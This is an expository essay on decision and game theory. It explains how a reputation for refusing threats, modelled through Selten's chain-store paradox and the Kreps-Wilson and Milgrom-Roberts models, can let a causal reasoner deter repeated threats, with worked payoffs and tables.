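# Reputation in repeated games as a causal reasoner's defence against threats

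## Threats, causal decision theory and reputation

In game theory, an agent's reputation is what others believe about its type, meaning its preferences or its fixed rules of conduct. They form this belief from their initial assumptions and from what they have seen the agent do. An agent that expects further dealings may therefore accept a loss now to shape that belief. A standard example is refusing a threat, which hurts the agent but may lead later threateners who learn of the refusal to leave it alone. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, described adversaries who watch and interpret one another, each acting "with a view to the expectations that he creates".

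According to causal decision theory, one of the main theories of rational choice, an agent should choose the act whose expected effects are best, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence. Critics point out that agents who follow the theory are easy to exploit with threats. They give in when they are sure that the threatener will carry out the threat and that the harm would be worse than giving in, so a threatener who knows this has good reason to threaten them. If concern for reputation leads the same agents to refuse, the criticism is much weaker wherever reputations can form.

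### A single threat

A threatener decides whether to threaten a target. If it does, the target either yields to the demand or refuses, and after a refusal the threatener carries out the threat, at a loss to itself. Neither party's actions affect any later encounter. The payoffs below follow *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982), which used them for competition between firms. They require a > 1 and 0 < b < 1. The figures on the right use a = 2 and b = 1/2.

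| Outcome | Target | Threatener | Example (target, threatener) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | a | 0 | 2, 0 |
| Threat, target yields | 0 | b | 0, 1/2 |
| Threat, target refuses | -1 | b - 1 | -1, -1/2 |

Each party's payoffs are on that party's own scale, so the target's 2 cannot be meaningfully compared with the threatener's 1/2. On the target's scale, yielding is 0 and the extra harm from refusing is 1 unit. The target's loss from yielding is a units.

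Suppose that the threat has arrived. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives a formula, due to the philosopher David Lewis, for what the target should do. Let each K be one way the world might be in the respects that the agent's act cannot influence. The expected utility of an act A is then

EU(A) = Σ P(K) × U(K and A),

where P(K) is the probability of K and U is the utility of doing A when K holds. Here the target might be unsure why it faces a threat at all. Perhaps the threatener expected it to yield, or perhaps the threatener expected a refusal and blundered. Its reply can change neither fact, and under both of them yielding gives 0 and refusing gives -1. The probabilities therefore drop out, and the causal reasoner yields.

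The threatener can predict that the target will yield, so it makes the threat, which gets it 1/2 instead of the 0 it would get by doing nothing. This reasoning is called backward induction, which solves a finite game by working from the last move to the first and assuming a best reply at every step. The target ends with 0. If the threatener had expected a refusal, it would not have made the threat, and the target would have kept 2.

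In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Schwarz describes the same situation between two people. Donald has committed an indiscretion, and Stormy considers blackmailing him. If he refuses and exposes her, both suffer, so he does better to pay. Stormy knows this, so it is in her interest to blackmail him. Donald would be better off if she thought he was irrational enough to expose her. Schwarz still thinks that a person in Donald's place should pay. He argues that once the blackmail has happened, avoiding it is no longer an option.

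If the target announced beforehand that it would refuse any threat, the announcement would be consistent with a Nash equilibrium but not credible. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone, and Kreps and Wilson point out that this game has two. In one, the threatener threatens and the target yields. In the other, the target plans to refuse any threat and the threatener, expecting this, makes none. The target loses nothing by having that plan as long as no threat comes. But if one did come, the target would lose 1 by refusing, so a target with these payoffs would drop the plan. Kreps and Wilson therefore call the second equilibrium "imperfect", and backward induction rules it out. The first equilibrium survives because each party would still want to make its move when the time came.

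The target's problem is that it cannot make its plan believable. If it could visibly bind itself before any threat arrived, causal decision theory would favour doing so, because the binding would cause the threatener to stay away and leave the target with 2 instead of 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws the same distinction in discussing a related puzzle, where a causal decision theorist can think it rational to cultivate a disposition but irrational to perform the act that the disposition later produces.

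### Why the threat has to be a committed one

The example stipulates that the threatener carries out its threat after a refusal. This matters because carrying out the threat hurts the threatener too. Suppose it could back down instead, leaving both parties where they would have been without a threat. After a refusal it would back down, since that gives it 0 rather than -1/2. Backward induction, which left the target defenceless in the original example, would then protect the target. The target would foresee that the threatener would back down and would refuse, so the threat would never be worth making.

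A committed threat is one that the threatener will carry out if the target refuses, even though doing so also leaves the threatener worse off. Ellsberg's *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), first given as a lecture in 1959, treats this as the threatener's central problem. Threats are inherently implausible because carrying them out is usually irrational or harmful to the threatener. Ellsberg's remedies include binding oneself irrevocably, putting up a forfeit, and appearing to be (or being) irrational. *Factors of extortion scenarios* adds that a threatener who is a pure causal reasoner may be unable to commit in this way, in which case targets might ignore its threats.

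Many threats are neither certain to be carried out nor obvious bluffs, so the target has to judge how likely punishment is. One of Ellsberg's examples was a New York bank teller who read a note from an elderly woman saying that the glass in front of her held acid. The mathematician Casselman explains how Ellsberg analysed such choices in *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion*. If complying costs the victim 20, an unpunished refusal costs nothing and a punished one costs 100, then the victim should comply once the probability of punishment passes 1/5. By the same reasoning, under the standard payoffs, a target that keeps a when it calls a bluff should refuse as long as the probability that the threatener follows through is below a/(a + 1), which is 2/3 when a = 2. Below that level, a causal reasoner refuses even in a single encounter, without needing a reputation. A committed threat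 is harder to resist because the threatener will follow through with probability 1.

### The same game as market entry

Kreps and Wilson took their payoffs from the chain-store game of the economist Reinhard Selten. A chain store has a local market to itself, and a rival decides whether to enter. If it does, the store can either acquiesce and share the market or fight a price war in which both lose money. The target of a threat corresponds to the store, and the threatener to the rival. Making a threat is like entering the market, and holding back is like staying out. Yielding to the threat is like acquiescing, and refusing is like fighting. The payoffs are identical, and so is the reasoning. Once the rival has entered, the store does better to acquiesce, and the rival enters because it can foresee this.

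In a price war, the chain store does the damage itself by cutting its prices, but when a target refuses a threat, the threatener does the damage. This difference doesn't matter if the threatener is committed, because a committed threatener has no decision left once the target has replied. The target's refusal then causes the loss to both sides as surely as the store's price cut does.

The threat game therefore matches the chain-store game only if the threatener carries out the threat after a refusal and would rather never have made the threat than have it refused. The second condition requires b - 1 to be negative. When both conditions hold, economists' results about the chain-store game carry over to threats, which is useful because economists have studied that game in far more detail.

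### How likely refusal must be

Backward induction assumed that the threatener knew how the target would reply. Usually it can only estimate. Let q be the probability that it gives to a refusal. A threat then brings it b with probability 1 - q and b - 1 with probability q, so its expected payoff is

(1 - q)b + q(b - 1) = b - q.

Holding back brings 0, so making a threat is worthwhile only if q, the threatener's probability that the target will refuse, is below b. Kreps and Wilson state the same condition in terms of acquiescence, where an entrant needs a chance of at least 1 - b that the store will acquiesce. With b = 1/2, a target is safe once the threatener thinks refusal is more likely than not. The threatener doesn't have to be certain of refusal, which is part of why reputation can work.

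The threshold b is the threatener's gain from a target that yields, divided by the sum of that gain and its loss from a target that refuses. In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice can press a button that destroys all of Bob's money but loses her $500, and she demands $1,000 for not pressing it. She stands to gain $1,000 or lose $500, so b is 1,000/1,500, or 2/3, and Bob deters her only if she puts the chance of refusal above that. In a second version of the example, Bob also has a button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money. If he is certain to press it in retaliation, she loses $2,500 when he refuses, and the threshold falls to 2/7. Increasing the threatener's loss from a refusal therefore reduces how much resolve the target has to convey.

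### Refusing for the sake of later threateners

None of this helps a causal reasoner who is already facing a lone threat. The reasoner's reply comes too late to change q, because the threatener has already decided. But the reply may change the next threatener's estimate, and causal decision theory counts that like any other effect of the act.

Suppose one other threatener is watching, and the target would yield to any threat it made. Refusing now leaves the target 1 worse off than yielding. If refusing also lowers the probability of the second threat by x, it brings an expected gain of xa. The target should therefore refuse when xa is greater than 1, or when x is greater than 1/2 if a = 2. If ten such threateners were watching and refusing lowered each one's probability of threatening by x, then x would only need to exceed 1/20.

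Economists described reputation effects before they modelled them. Kreps and Wilson quote the economist F. M. Scherer on the "demonstration effect" of sharp price cutting, by which a firm that fights a rival in one market discourages entry in others. *Factors of extortion scenarios* makes the corresponding point that giving in to a threat encourages others to try the same thing, so meeting a demand for $10,000 may cost the target much more than $10,000.

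Reputation can in this sense substitute for a different theory of choice. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) defend a rival rule on which an agent chooses as if fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. Such an agent can refuse even a one-off threat. A causal reasoner with a reputation to keep may also refuse, but it does so because of the effect on those it meets later, and without that effect it loses this reason to refuse. Schwarz deliberately removes the effect in his version of the blackmail case, where the victim is certain never to face a similar situation again and so has nothing to signal.

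The substitute therefore works only if later threats are in prospect. Even a long series may not be enough if everyone knows which threat is the last, as Selten argued with a chain store facing twenty markets in turn. The threatener must also think it possible that the target prefers refusing to yielding, like a version of Donald whom Schwarz imagines, proud enough to prefer taking Stormy down with him. If the threatener is certain that the target has the standard payoffs, it learns nothing about the target's type from a refusal.

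The target also has to be able to afford to refuse. Refusing Alice costs Bob $9,000 more than paying her, and each later demand of the same size that he deters saves him $1,000. He would have to deter more than nine of them to come out ahead, if he still had anything left to protect. On the standard scale, his a is only 1/9. Kreps and Wilson find that the basic pattern still holds when a is below 1 and enough encounters remain, though play near the end becomes more complicated.

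A refusal can deter later threateners only if they learn of it. Refusing may also be less effective against a threatener that makes many threats. Such a threatener has a reason to keep carrying them out because, as *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes, following through makes its future threats more credible. Some threateners, those for whom b is above 1, come out ahead even when the target refuses, so a reputation for refusing would not deter them and gains the target nothing.

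## Checking for a known last threat: the chain-store paradox

A causal reasoner refuses one threat to prevent others, but this defence can fail even when many threats lie ahead. *The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten 1974) describes a series of twenty encounters in which it fails completely because everyone knows which encounter is the last. The paper first circulated as a working paper, and later authors usually cite the 1978 journal version.

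### Twenty towns in turn

A chain store has a branch in each of twenty towns. Each town has one potential competitor, who gets a single chance to enter the local market. The competitors decide in a fixed order, and everyone sees what happened in the earlier towns. If a competitor enters, the store either acquiesces or fights a price war. Selten chose the payoffs below, and Rosenthal (1981) later analysed them in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*.

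| Outcome in one town | Chain store | Competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor stays out | 5 | 1 |
| Competitor enters, store acquiesces | 2 | 2 |
| Competitor enters, store fights | 0 | 0 |

The store wants the largest possible sum over the twenty towns, and it gives later towns the same weight as earlier ones.

These are the standard payoffs on a different scale. Subtracting 2 from the store's payoffs and halving the results gives 3/2, 0 and -1, so a is 3/2. Subtracting 1 from the competitor's payoffs and halving the results gives 0, 1/2 and -1/2, so b is 1/2, as before. The game therefore also describes a target that meets twenty potential threateners in turn, each of whom can make a committed threat and knows how the target answered the earlier ones.

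### Working back from the last town

The store has no later competitor to deter in town 20, so the last encounter is like a one-off encounter. The competitor enters and the store acquiesces, whatever happened in the first nineteen towns.

Fighting in town 19 would cost the store 2, which would be worthwhile only if it kept competitor 20 out and so raised the store's earnings in the last town from 2 to 5. Competitor 20 will enter regardless, so the store acquiesces in town 19. Competitor 19 can work this out and enters. The same reasoning applies to town 18, and so on back to town 1. All twenty competitors enter, the store acquiesces every time, and it earns 40 in total instead of the 100 it would have earned if they had all stayed out.

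For a causal reasoner, refusing is worthwhile only if it makes later threats less likely. Backward induction rules this out at every step, however large a is. Even a long record of refusals doesn't help. Milgrom and Roberts (1982) point out in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* that if the store had somehow fought every previous entrant, the next one would still expect it to acquiesce.

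Selten's result holds for any finite number of towns, as Dilmé and Kolb (2026) restate it in *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals*. The game has only one subgame-perfect equilibrium, and in it every competitor enters. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, each player's plan is a best reply at every point of the game, including points that the players never expected to reach. The store could also plan to fight everyone while all the competitors plan to stay out, and Rasmussen (2006), in *Reputation and Repeated Games*, notes that these plans form a Nash equilibrium. But they are not subgame-perfect, for the same reason that a plan to refuse was not in a single encounter.

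### Selten's deterrence theory

Selten called this reasoning the induction theory and compared it with the deterrence theory, under which the store should plan to fight in the early towns and acquiesce only in the last few, say the last three. If the first seventeen competitors believe this and stay out, the store earns 17 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 91.

The store can come out ahead even if several competitors test it. Compared with acquiescing, each fight costs it 2, and each competitor who stays out gains it 3. If it has to fight ten entrants before the next seven stay out, it still ends with 41, slightly more than the 40 it would get by always acquiescing. *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* (Trockel, 1986) gives a case in which seven fights keep the next nine competitors out, so the store has 45 before counting the last four towns. The plan does badly only if competitors keep entering. If all seventeen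 enter and the store fights them all, it ends with 6.

Selten accepted that the induction theory was logically correct, but he found deterrence "much more convincing" (quoted in *Isomorphic Strategy Spaces in Game Theory*, 2013) and admitted that he would follow it himself. He had met nobody who would follow the induction theory. This is why he called the result a paradox. In the abstract of *The Chain Store Paradox*, he warns readers not to mistake the story for a model of a real situation.

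Selten's own explanation was that people make decisions on three levels. At the routine level, they rely on what worked in situations that seem similar. At the imagination level, they picture how events might unfold after each choice. At the reasoning level, they analyse the problem explicitly with a simplified model, whose assumptions come from imagination. The levels can give different answers, and Selten thought that routine settles which one a person acts on. So a manager can understand the induction argument and still fight in town 1, having pictured how the other competitors would react to a price war.

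This explains why people might fight, but it doesn't show that fighting is the right choice. It is more useful to a causal reasoner as an account of how the competitors decide. If they decide by experience or imagination, a price war in town 1 may change what they do in town 2, which gives the store an ordinary causal reason to fight. The store has this reason even if its own reasoning is unlimited, as long as it expects the competitors to respond to its record.

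### Doubts about later moves

Rosenthal thought that players should always allow for this sort of uncertainty. In his approach, each player assigns a subjective probability to every later move and works backward using those probabilities. A causal reasoner would approach the game in much the same way, since it has to predict other players' later choices.

Rosenthal motivated the idea with an example. One player can take x dollars or pass the decision to a second player. The second player then chooses whether both get nothing or the first gets $1 million and the second gets $1. If the second player is certain to prefer a dollar to nothing, the first player should pass unless x is at least a million. But people Rosenthal asked would settle for less, even when he told them that the second player was very sensible. He concluded that when the stakes are high enough, people don't rely completely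 on others to act in their own interest.

Suppose competitor 20 sees a 10% chance that the store will fight in the last town, although fighting would only hurt the store. Entering is then worth 1.8 on average, so its advantage over staying out falls from 1 to 0.8. Rosenthal assumed that a player is less likely to make the better choice when its advantage is smaller. Competitor 20 is therefore slightly less likely to enter. This gives the store slightly more reason to fight in town 19, which gives competitor 19 more reason for doubt. Rosenthal argued that such doubts can grow quickly going back through the towns, until a large share of the competitors stay out.

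But the doubts grow only if the competitors respond to what they have seen. If competitor 20 put the chance of a fight at 10% whatever happened in town 19, fighting there would not deter it, and the store would do better by 2 if it acquiesced. If a fight in town 19 raised competitor 20's estimate from 10% to 60%, competitor 20 would stay out, and the store would lose 2 in town 19 but gain 3 in town 20. Rosenthal left out the details of how players form their estimates, but his conclusion follows in Selten's game only if a fight raises them.

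### Why past conduct is no guide

In Selten's game the competitors have no reason to revise their estimates in this way. Milgrom and Roberts trace the problem to common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without limit. Here it is common knowledge that the store's best reply to entry is to acquiesce, and that a competitor's best reply to a store that will acquiesce is to enter.

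If the store fought in town 1 anyway, the second competitor would be surprised but still certain of the store's payoffs. It would have no explanation of the fight that made another one likely. Milgrom and Roberts call past behaviour "utterly irrelevant in forecasting future behavior" in this situation, and regard that irrelevance as the heart of the paradox. Trockel also argues that the store cannot gain a reputation as a predator when everyone knows that it isn't one.

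The argument therefore depends on certainty about the target as well as on a known last threat. If the competitors think the store might be a resolute type, a fight can count as evidence that it is, and even a small doubt can restore deterrence in a long series. Dilmé and Kolb show that the doubt has to last. In their model, public news about the store's type arrives after each encounter, and the outcome returns to Selten's as that news comes to reveal the type perfectly. In a series with a known end, reputation therefore doesn't protect a causal reasoner whose preferences are plain to everyone.

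Trockel tried to restore deterrence while keeping the payoffs known to everyone. In his version of the game, the store chooses its response before learning whether the competitor has entered, and the competitor doesn't see the choice. He argues that the order shouldn't matter, because the response takes effect only if the competitor enters. Planning to fight then costs the store nothing as long as the competitor stays out, and a competitor who expects a fight stays out. Deterrence is therefore an equilibrium of a kind that Selten's version excludes.

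For a causal reasoner, though, the order of moves matters. Trockel's store cannot reconsider after the competitor enters. A target that can reconsider when the threat arrives is playing Selten's game, and in the last encounter a causal reasoner with these payoffs would change its mind and yield.

### When the series has no known end

If the series has no last encounter, backward induction cannot start. Milgrom and Roberts say that with infinitely many potential entrants, it is easy to find an equilibrium in which the store's threat to fight is credible. In one such equilibrium, competitors stay out as long as the store has never acquiesced, and the store fights anyone who enters. If it ever acquiesces, all later competitors enter and it acquiesces to each one.

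Suppose the store gives each town 90% of the weight of the town before it. Fighting an entrant lowers its payoff by 2 now but keeps later competitors out, which raises its payoff by 3 in every later town. The weighted gains add up to 3 × (0.9 + 0.81 + ...), or 27. This exceeds the 2 it loses now, so the store fights, and competitors who foresee this stay out. A store that gave later towns too little weight would acquiesce instead.

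The same endless game has other equilibria. In the simplest, every competitor enters regardless of what has happened before, and the store always acquiesces. Each competitor does best to enter because the store won't fight. The store does best to acquiesce because fighting would lose it 2 without deterring later competitors, who ignore its record. This is an equilibrium however patient the store is.

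Other equilibria give the store partial protection. For example, competitors might stay out of odd-numbered towns and enter even-numbered ones, while the store would fight only in the odd-numbered towns. If it ever acquiesced in one of those, all later competitors would enter. With the same 90% weighting, fighting an entrant in an odd-numbered town costs the store 2 and protects later gains worth about 12.8, so it would fight. It would acquiesce in even-numbered towns because fighting there wouldn't deter any later entry.

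Rasmussen presents the general result, the folk theorem. If an endlessly repeated game meets a technical condition and the players care enough about the future, almost any pattern of play over a finite stretch can be part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium. He concludes that merely saying a particular pattern arises in such an equilibrium is meaningless. His version covers players who meet repeatedly, so it doesn't apply directly to Selten's game, where each competitor moves only once. But the examples above show that deterrence is only one of several possible outcomes.

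Repetition alone therefore doesn't protect a causal reasoner. It makes refusing reasonable if the threateners treat past refusals as a sign of future ones. If they don't, and the reasoner knows this, it will yield to every threat without ever making a mistake by its own standards.

### Whether anyone knows which threat is last

Selten's argument can still apply when the target doesn't know which threat will be the last, as real people and organisations almost never do. Suppose everyone knows that there will be at most twenty threats, but not how many. The target would yield to a twentieth threat if one came, so refusing the nineteenth could not prevent the twentieth. The target would therefore yield to the nineteenth as well, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier threat, back to the first. Rasmussen accordingly treats a game that must end by some known date as a finite game, even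 when the exact end is uncertain. An official with a fixed term may be in this position if only a limited number of threats can be made before the term ends.

If the series instead has a constant 10% chance of stopping after each threat, the target can expect nine more on average, however many it has already faced. The series will almost certainly end, but no threat is ever known to be the last. The calculation is the same as for the store that gave each town 90% of the weight of the one before, so deterrence is again an equilibrium, as is always yielding.

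Most real cases fall in between. No firm will face a million extortionists, and in strict logic that upper limit is enough for backward induction, but only if the limit is common knowledge and the players trust one another's reasoning through a million steps. Rosenthal doubted that a firm would behave very differently early in a long finite series than in an endless one. That seems right when the limit is remote or vague, but much less convincing when the end is close and everyone knows the date.

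The target and the threateners may also have different information about when the threats will end. If only the target knows that a threat is the last, a causal reasoner with the standard payoffs will yield to it, but a threatener who expects the series to continue cannot count on this. A threatener who could prove to the target that no one would ever threaten it again would remove the target's reason to refuse. Any threatener would like the target to believe this, so the target should be slow to believe it without good evidence.

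## Working out how much doubt deters threats

Kreps and Wilson kept Selten's assumption that everyone knows which encounter is the last, but gave the threateners a small doubt about the target's preferences. Their model shows how large the doubt has to be to deter a threat, given what a threatener stands to gain or lose and how many encounters remain.

### The two types of target

A target meets a series of threateners one at a time, and each knows how the target answered earlier threats. The target is one of two types. The ordinary type has the standard payoffs, so it would yield if no later threat depended on its reply. The resolute type gets 0 from refusing a threat and -1 from yielding, so it would refuse even if it faced only one threat. Its costs may be lower than outsiders suppose, or it may enjoy being tough. The target knows its type, while the threateners initially assign probability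 p0 to its being resolute.

Let n be the number of encounters left, including the present one, and let p be the threatener's current belief that the target is resolute. In Kreps and Wilson's solution, the players act as follows:

- The threatener holds back if p is above b^n (b to the power n) and threatens if p is below it. If the two are equal, it holds back with probability 1/a.
- The resolute type always refuses.
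- The ordinary type yields to the last threat. Before that, it refuses for certain if p is at least b^(n-1). If p is lower, it refuses with probability (1 - b^(n-1))p / ((1 - p)b^(n-1)).

An encounter without a threat reveals nothing, so p stays the same. A refusal raises p to b^(n-1), or leaves it unchanged if it was already higher. If the target yields, p drops to 0 and stays there.

These strategies and beliefs form what Kreps and Wilson call a sequential equilibrium. Subgame perfection is too weak a test here because the threateners don't know which type of target they face, so a sequential equilibrium includes beliefs as well as plans. Whenever players have to act, they assign a probability to anything they cannot observe, such as the target's type. They derive it from the other players' strategies by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, wherever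 the rule applies. Given those beliefs, each player's plan must be a best reply at every point of the game, as under subgame perfection.

### Why less doubt is enough early on

Only a resolute target would refuse the last threat. The last threatener therefore holds back if p is above b, as in a single encounter.

With two encounters left, an ordinary target might also refuse, to deter the last threatener. But refusing helps it only if the last threatener's belief then reaches at least b. Let r be the overall probability of a refusal, counting both types. The resolute type always refuses, so by Bayes' rule the belief after a refusal is p/r, which is at least b as long as r is at most p/b. The threatener with two encounters left can therefore expect a refusal with probability p/b. It holds back if p/b is above b, which means p is above b².

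The same step works with three encounters left. A refusal now has to bring belief up to b², so r is p/b², and the threatener holds back if p is above b³. Each further encounter multiplies the threshold by b. It takes less doubt to deter early threateners because an ordinary target has more to protect at that point and so is more likely to refuse.

### A prior of 1/10

Kreps and Wilson illustrate the solution with p0 = 1/10 and b = 1/2. The table follows their example with a = 2. The rows for the last two encounters assume that every threatener from the third-last onwards has made a threat and the target has refused it.

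| Encounters left | Belief that target is resolute | Threatener | Ordinary type, if threatened | Belief after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 1/10 | Holds back | Refuses | 1/10 |
| 4 | 1/10 | Holds back | Refuses with probability 7/9 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 1/10 | Threatens | Refuses with probability 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | Threatens with probability 1/2 | Refuses with probability 1/3 | 1/2 |
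| 1 | 1/2 | Threatens with probability 1/2 | Yields | 1 |

With four encounters left, the threshold is 1/16, so a belief of 1/10 is enough to deter the threatener. With three left, the threshold rises to 1/8, which is more than 1/10, so the threatener makes its first threat.

In equilibrium, the ordinary type can neither always refuse this threat nor always yield to it. If it always refused, a refusal would be no evidence of its type, belief would stay at 1/10, and the next threatener would go ahead, so the target would lose 1 and gain nothing. If it always yielded, a refusal would prove that the target was resolute, and both remaining threateners would hold back. The ordinary type could then gain 4 for a loss of 1 by refusing, so it would want to refuse.

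Refusing with probability 1/3 lies between these extremes. The threatener expects a refusal with probability 1/10 + (9/10 × 1/3), or 4/10. Since this is below b, the threat is still worth making, though its expected payoff is only 1/10. If the target refuses, belief rises to (1/10)/(4/10), or 1/4.

That is exactly the threshold for two encounters, so the next threatener is indifferent and holds back half the time. By refusing, the ordinary type therefore lost 1 and got an even chance of gaining 2. It breaks even on average, so it is willing to choose at random whether to refuse. If the next threatener holds back, belief stays at 1/4. The last threatener is deterred only if belief is above 1/2, so it then makes a threat, and the ordinary type yields.

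In Selten's game of twenty towns, b is also 1/2. A prior of 1/10 would keep the first seventeen competitors out and give an ordinary store an expected total payoff of 91 on his scale, the same as under his deterrence theory.

### Why the ordinary type refuses

The ordinary type's reasons for refusing are purely causal. Suppose that in the example a threat arrives by mistake with ten encounters left. If the target refuses, it loses 1 now, but belief stays at 1/10, so the next six threateners hold back, which is worth 12. If the target yields, it gets 0 now and can expect 0 from the later encounters. It therefore prefers to refuse by 11 units, even though it treats the present threat as a fact that its reply cannot change.

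Refusing at this early stage preserves the target's reputation but doesn't improve it, since both types would have refused. In the example, seventeen out of twenty threateners hold back because they can work out that the target would refuse, even though they have never seen it refuse anything.

The target loses this protection the first time it yields. A resolute target never yields, so yielding proves that the target is ordinary. From then on, everyone knows its payoffs, as in Selten's game, and every later threatener goes ahead.

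Kreps and Wilson also assume that a target that has yielded once cannot recover its reputation by refusing later. They admit that this is "somewhat arbitrary", because Bayes' rule doesn't determine what to believe after an event that should never happen. But the equilibrium limits what threateners can believe after such a refusal. Suppose the target has already yielded and then refuses with two encounters left. If that refusal raised the last threatener's belief above 1/2, an ordinary target would always refuse at that point to win its reputation back, and the strategies would no longer be an equilibrium.

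Real threateners may be more forgiving, which could weaken the defence. If a target can yield today and repair its reputation tomorrow, it has less to lose by yielding. Kreps and Wilson accept that they "loaded the deck" in this respect and remark that reputation seems more powerful when it is more fragile.

### Very small doubts

With b = 1/2, ten remaining encounters are enough to deter a threatener who thinks the target has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being resolute, because (1/2)^10 is 1/1,024, which is less than 1/1,000. With more than ten left, the ordinary type would be certain to refuse. The table gives the smallest number of remaining encounters that deters the threatener for other values of p0 and b.

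| Prior p0 | b = 1/4 | b = 1/2 | b = 9/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2 | 4 | 22 |
| 1 in 100 | 4 | 7 | 44 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 10 | 66 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 20 | 132 |

The prior has a fairly small effect on how many encounters the target needs. With b = 1/2, a doubt a thousand times smaller requires only about ten more. The threatener's stakes matter a great deal. When b is 9/10, a threatener gains nine times as much from a target that yields as it loses from one that refuses, so the target needs a much longer series. The value of a doesn't affect these numbers as long as it is above 1.

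If the series is longer than the number in the table, the extra encounters are all protected. With p0 = 1/1,000 and b = 1/2, only the last nine threateners make a threat, so the ordinary type's average payoff per encounter is 0.55a in a series of twenty and 0.991a in a series of a thousand. As the series grows, the average approaches a for any p0 above zero. If p0 is exactly zero, the average is 0 for a series of any length. This jump between zero doubt and the slightest doubt appears only in the limit. In a series of nine encounters, a doubt of one in a thousand is too small to raise the ordinary type's expected total above 0.

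Kreps and Wilson explain why the unprotected part doesn't grow with the series. A threat is worth making only if the probability of refusal is no higher than b, so each refusal multiplies belief by at least 1/b. With b = 1/2, belief at least doubles. Starting from 1/1,000, nine refusals would raise it above 1/2, so no one would make a tenth threat.

A target can also gain by raising the prior before the series begins. With b = 1/2, doubling p0 protects one more encounter. Kreps and Wilson note that a chain store's preparations, such as building extra capacity, only have to make its rivals think a price war is more likely to be profitable for the store, whether or not it would be.

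### Suspecting a fixed rule

The threateners' doubt can be about whether the target is free to choose, rather than about what it wants. In Milgrom and Roberts's model, everyone knows that a target free to choose would lose by refusing a single threat, but only the target knows how much. The threateners think there is a small chance that the target follows a fixed rule of refusing every threat, and another small chance that it follows a fixed rule of always yielding. The threateners also differ in how much they stand to gain.

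This means no one has to choose at random. A target refuses if its cost is below a cutoff and yields if it is above. The cutoff falls as fewer encounters remain, and in the last one only a target bound by the rule refuses. The threateners cannot see the cost, so they are still uncertain how the target will reply. A target's reputation is what its past refusals imply about its cost, plus the remaining possibility that it always refuses.

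Milgrom and Roberts find that more targets refuse when more encounters remain, when less time passes between them, when refusing does less harm to the target, and when threateners suspect more strongly that the target always refuses. These effects reinforce themselves, because when more targets are willing to refuse, fewer threateners make threats, which makes a reputation for refusing more valuable and refusing more attractive. Suspicion that the target always yields only encourages an early threatener to test the target.

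They also calculate how many threats a target would face if it refused every one. In their example, each threatener loses at least three times as much when the target refuses as it gains when the target yields, so b is at most 1/4. If the probability of the refusing rule is about one in a thousand, at most four threateners make a threat, however long the series is. The limit rises to nine for a probability of one in a million and fourteen for one in a billion.

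Milgrom and Roberts give several reasons why threateners might have such a doubt. The target might be playing a larger game in which refusing is the better choice, or it might have committed in advance to refusing. If it is an organisation, many people with different aims shape its decisions, which may not serve any single aim. It might also be mistaken about how threateners respond. A target with none of these peculiarities can still benefit if threateners aren't sure that it has none.

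### Payoffs that everyone knows

Paul Milgrom pointed out to Kreps and Wilson that even this much doubt isn't necessary. All the threateners can know that the target is ordinary, and reputation can still work, if they aren't sure that the other threateners know it too. Milgrom and Roberts prove the point with an example of one target and two threateners. On the standard scale, a is 5 and b is 1/5. Three situations are equally likely:

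- Resolute: the target refuses every threat.
- Hidden: the target is ordinary, but the last threatener cannot tell this situation from the resolute one.
- Exposed: the target is ordinary, and the last threatener knows it.

The first threatener always knows which situation it is in. An ordinary target knows that it is ordinary but not whether it is hidden or exposed.

Suppose the target is exposed, so that everyone knows it is ordinary, and the first threatener makes a threat. The target sees an even chance that it is hidden. If it is hidden and refuses, the last threatener will still see an even chance that it is resolute, which is well above b, and will hold back. By refusing, the target therefore loses 1 and has an even chance of gaining 5, for an expected net gain of 1.5. Yielding would leave it known to be ordinary in either case and bring it 0. The target would therefore refuse, and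 the first threatener, foreseeing this, makes no threat.

The first threatener holds back even though it knows the target's type. It also knows that the target knows this, and so on without limit. The last threatener knows the target's type too, but the target isn't sure that it does. Selten's argument requires common knowledge among all the players, which Kreps and Wilson call a very strong assumption about any real situation.

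### Whether the same doubt could lead elsewhere

Kreps and Wilson use a finite series of games, which has far fewer equilibria than an endless one, but they need a condition on beliefs to rule out some odd equilibria.

Suppose two encounters remain, b is 1/2 and p0 is 2/3. There is a sequential equilibrium in which the first threatener makes a threat and both types yield to it. The last threatener then makes a threat if the target refused the first one and holds back if it yielded. This requires the last threatener to treat a refusal as evidence of weakness and lower its belief from 2/3 to 1/4. Bayes' rule allows this because neither type refuses in this equilibrium.

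Kreps and Wilson regard such beliefs as unreasonable, since a resolute target seems at least as likely as an ordinary one to refuse unexpectedly. They call beliefs plausible if replacing some instances of yielding in the target's record with refusals never makes the target look less resolute. If beliefs are plausible and p0 doesn't equal one of the thresholds, every sequential equilibrium leads to the same play as the one they describe. The same pattern holds if a single threatener returns each time, provided the target knows the threatener's payoffs. If the target doesn't, the threatener also has a reputation to protect, and the two sides may fight for some time before one gives in.

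Milgrom and Roberts don't need such a condition. Their resolute target follows a rule and cannot yield, so yielding always proves that the target isn't resolute. Their equilibrium is the only sequential equilibrium of their game.

### Whether the result depends on the assumed types

Both uniqueness results assume a particular list of possible targets, and a different list could change the outcome. In the simplest example, from Wolitzky's *Lecture 9* (2024), the threateners suspect only that the target might always yield, and the outcome is the same as in Selten's game.

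The same kind of objection applies to less obvious rules. Suppose the threateners suspect that the target refuses in odd-numbered encounters and yields in even-numbered ones. An ordinary target would then do well to copy this pattern early in a long series, because if it refused in an even-numbered encounter, it would show that it wasn't following the rule and lose its protection in all the others. By copying the pattern, it would get a reputation that covered only half of its encounters.

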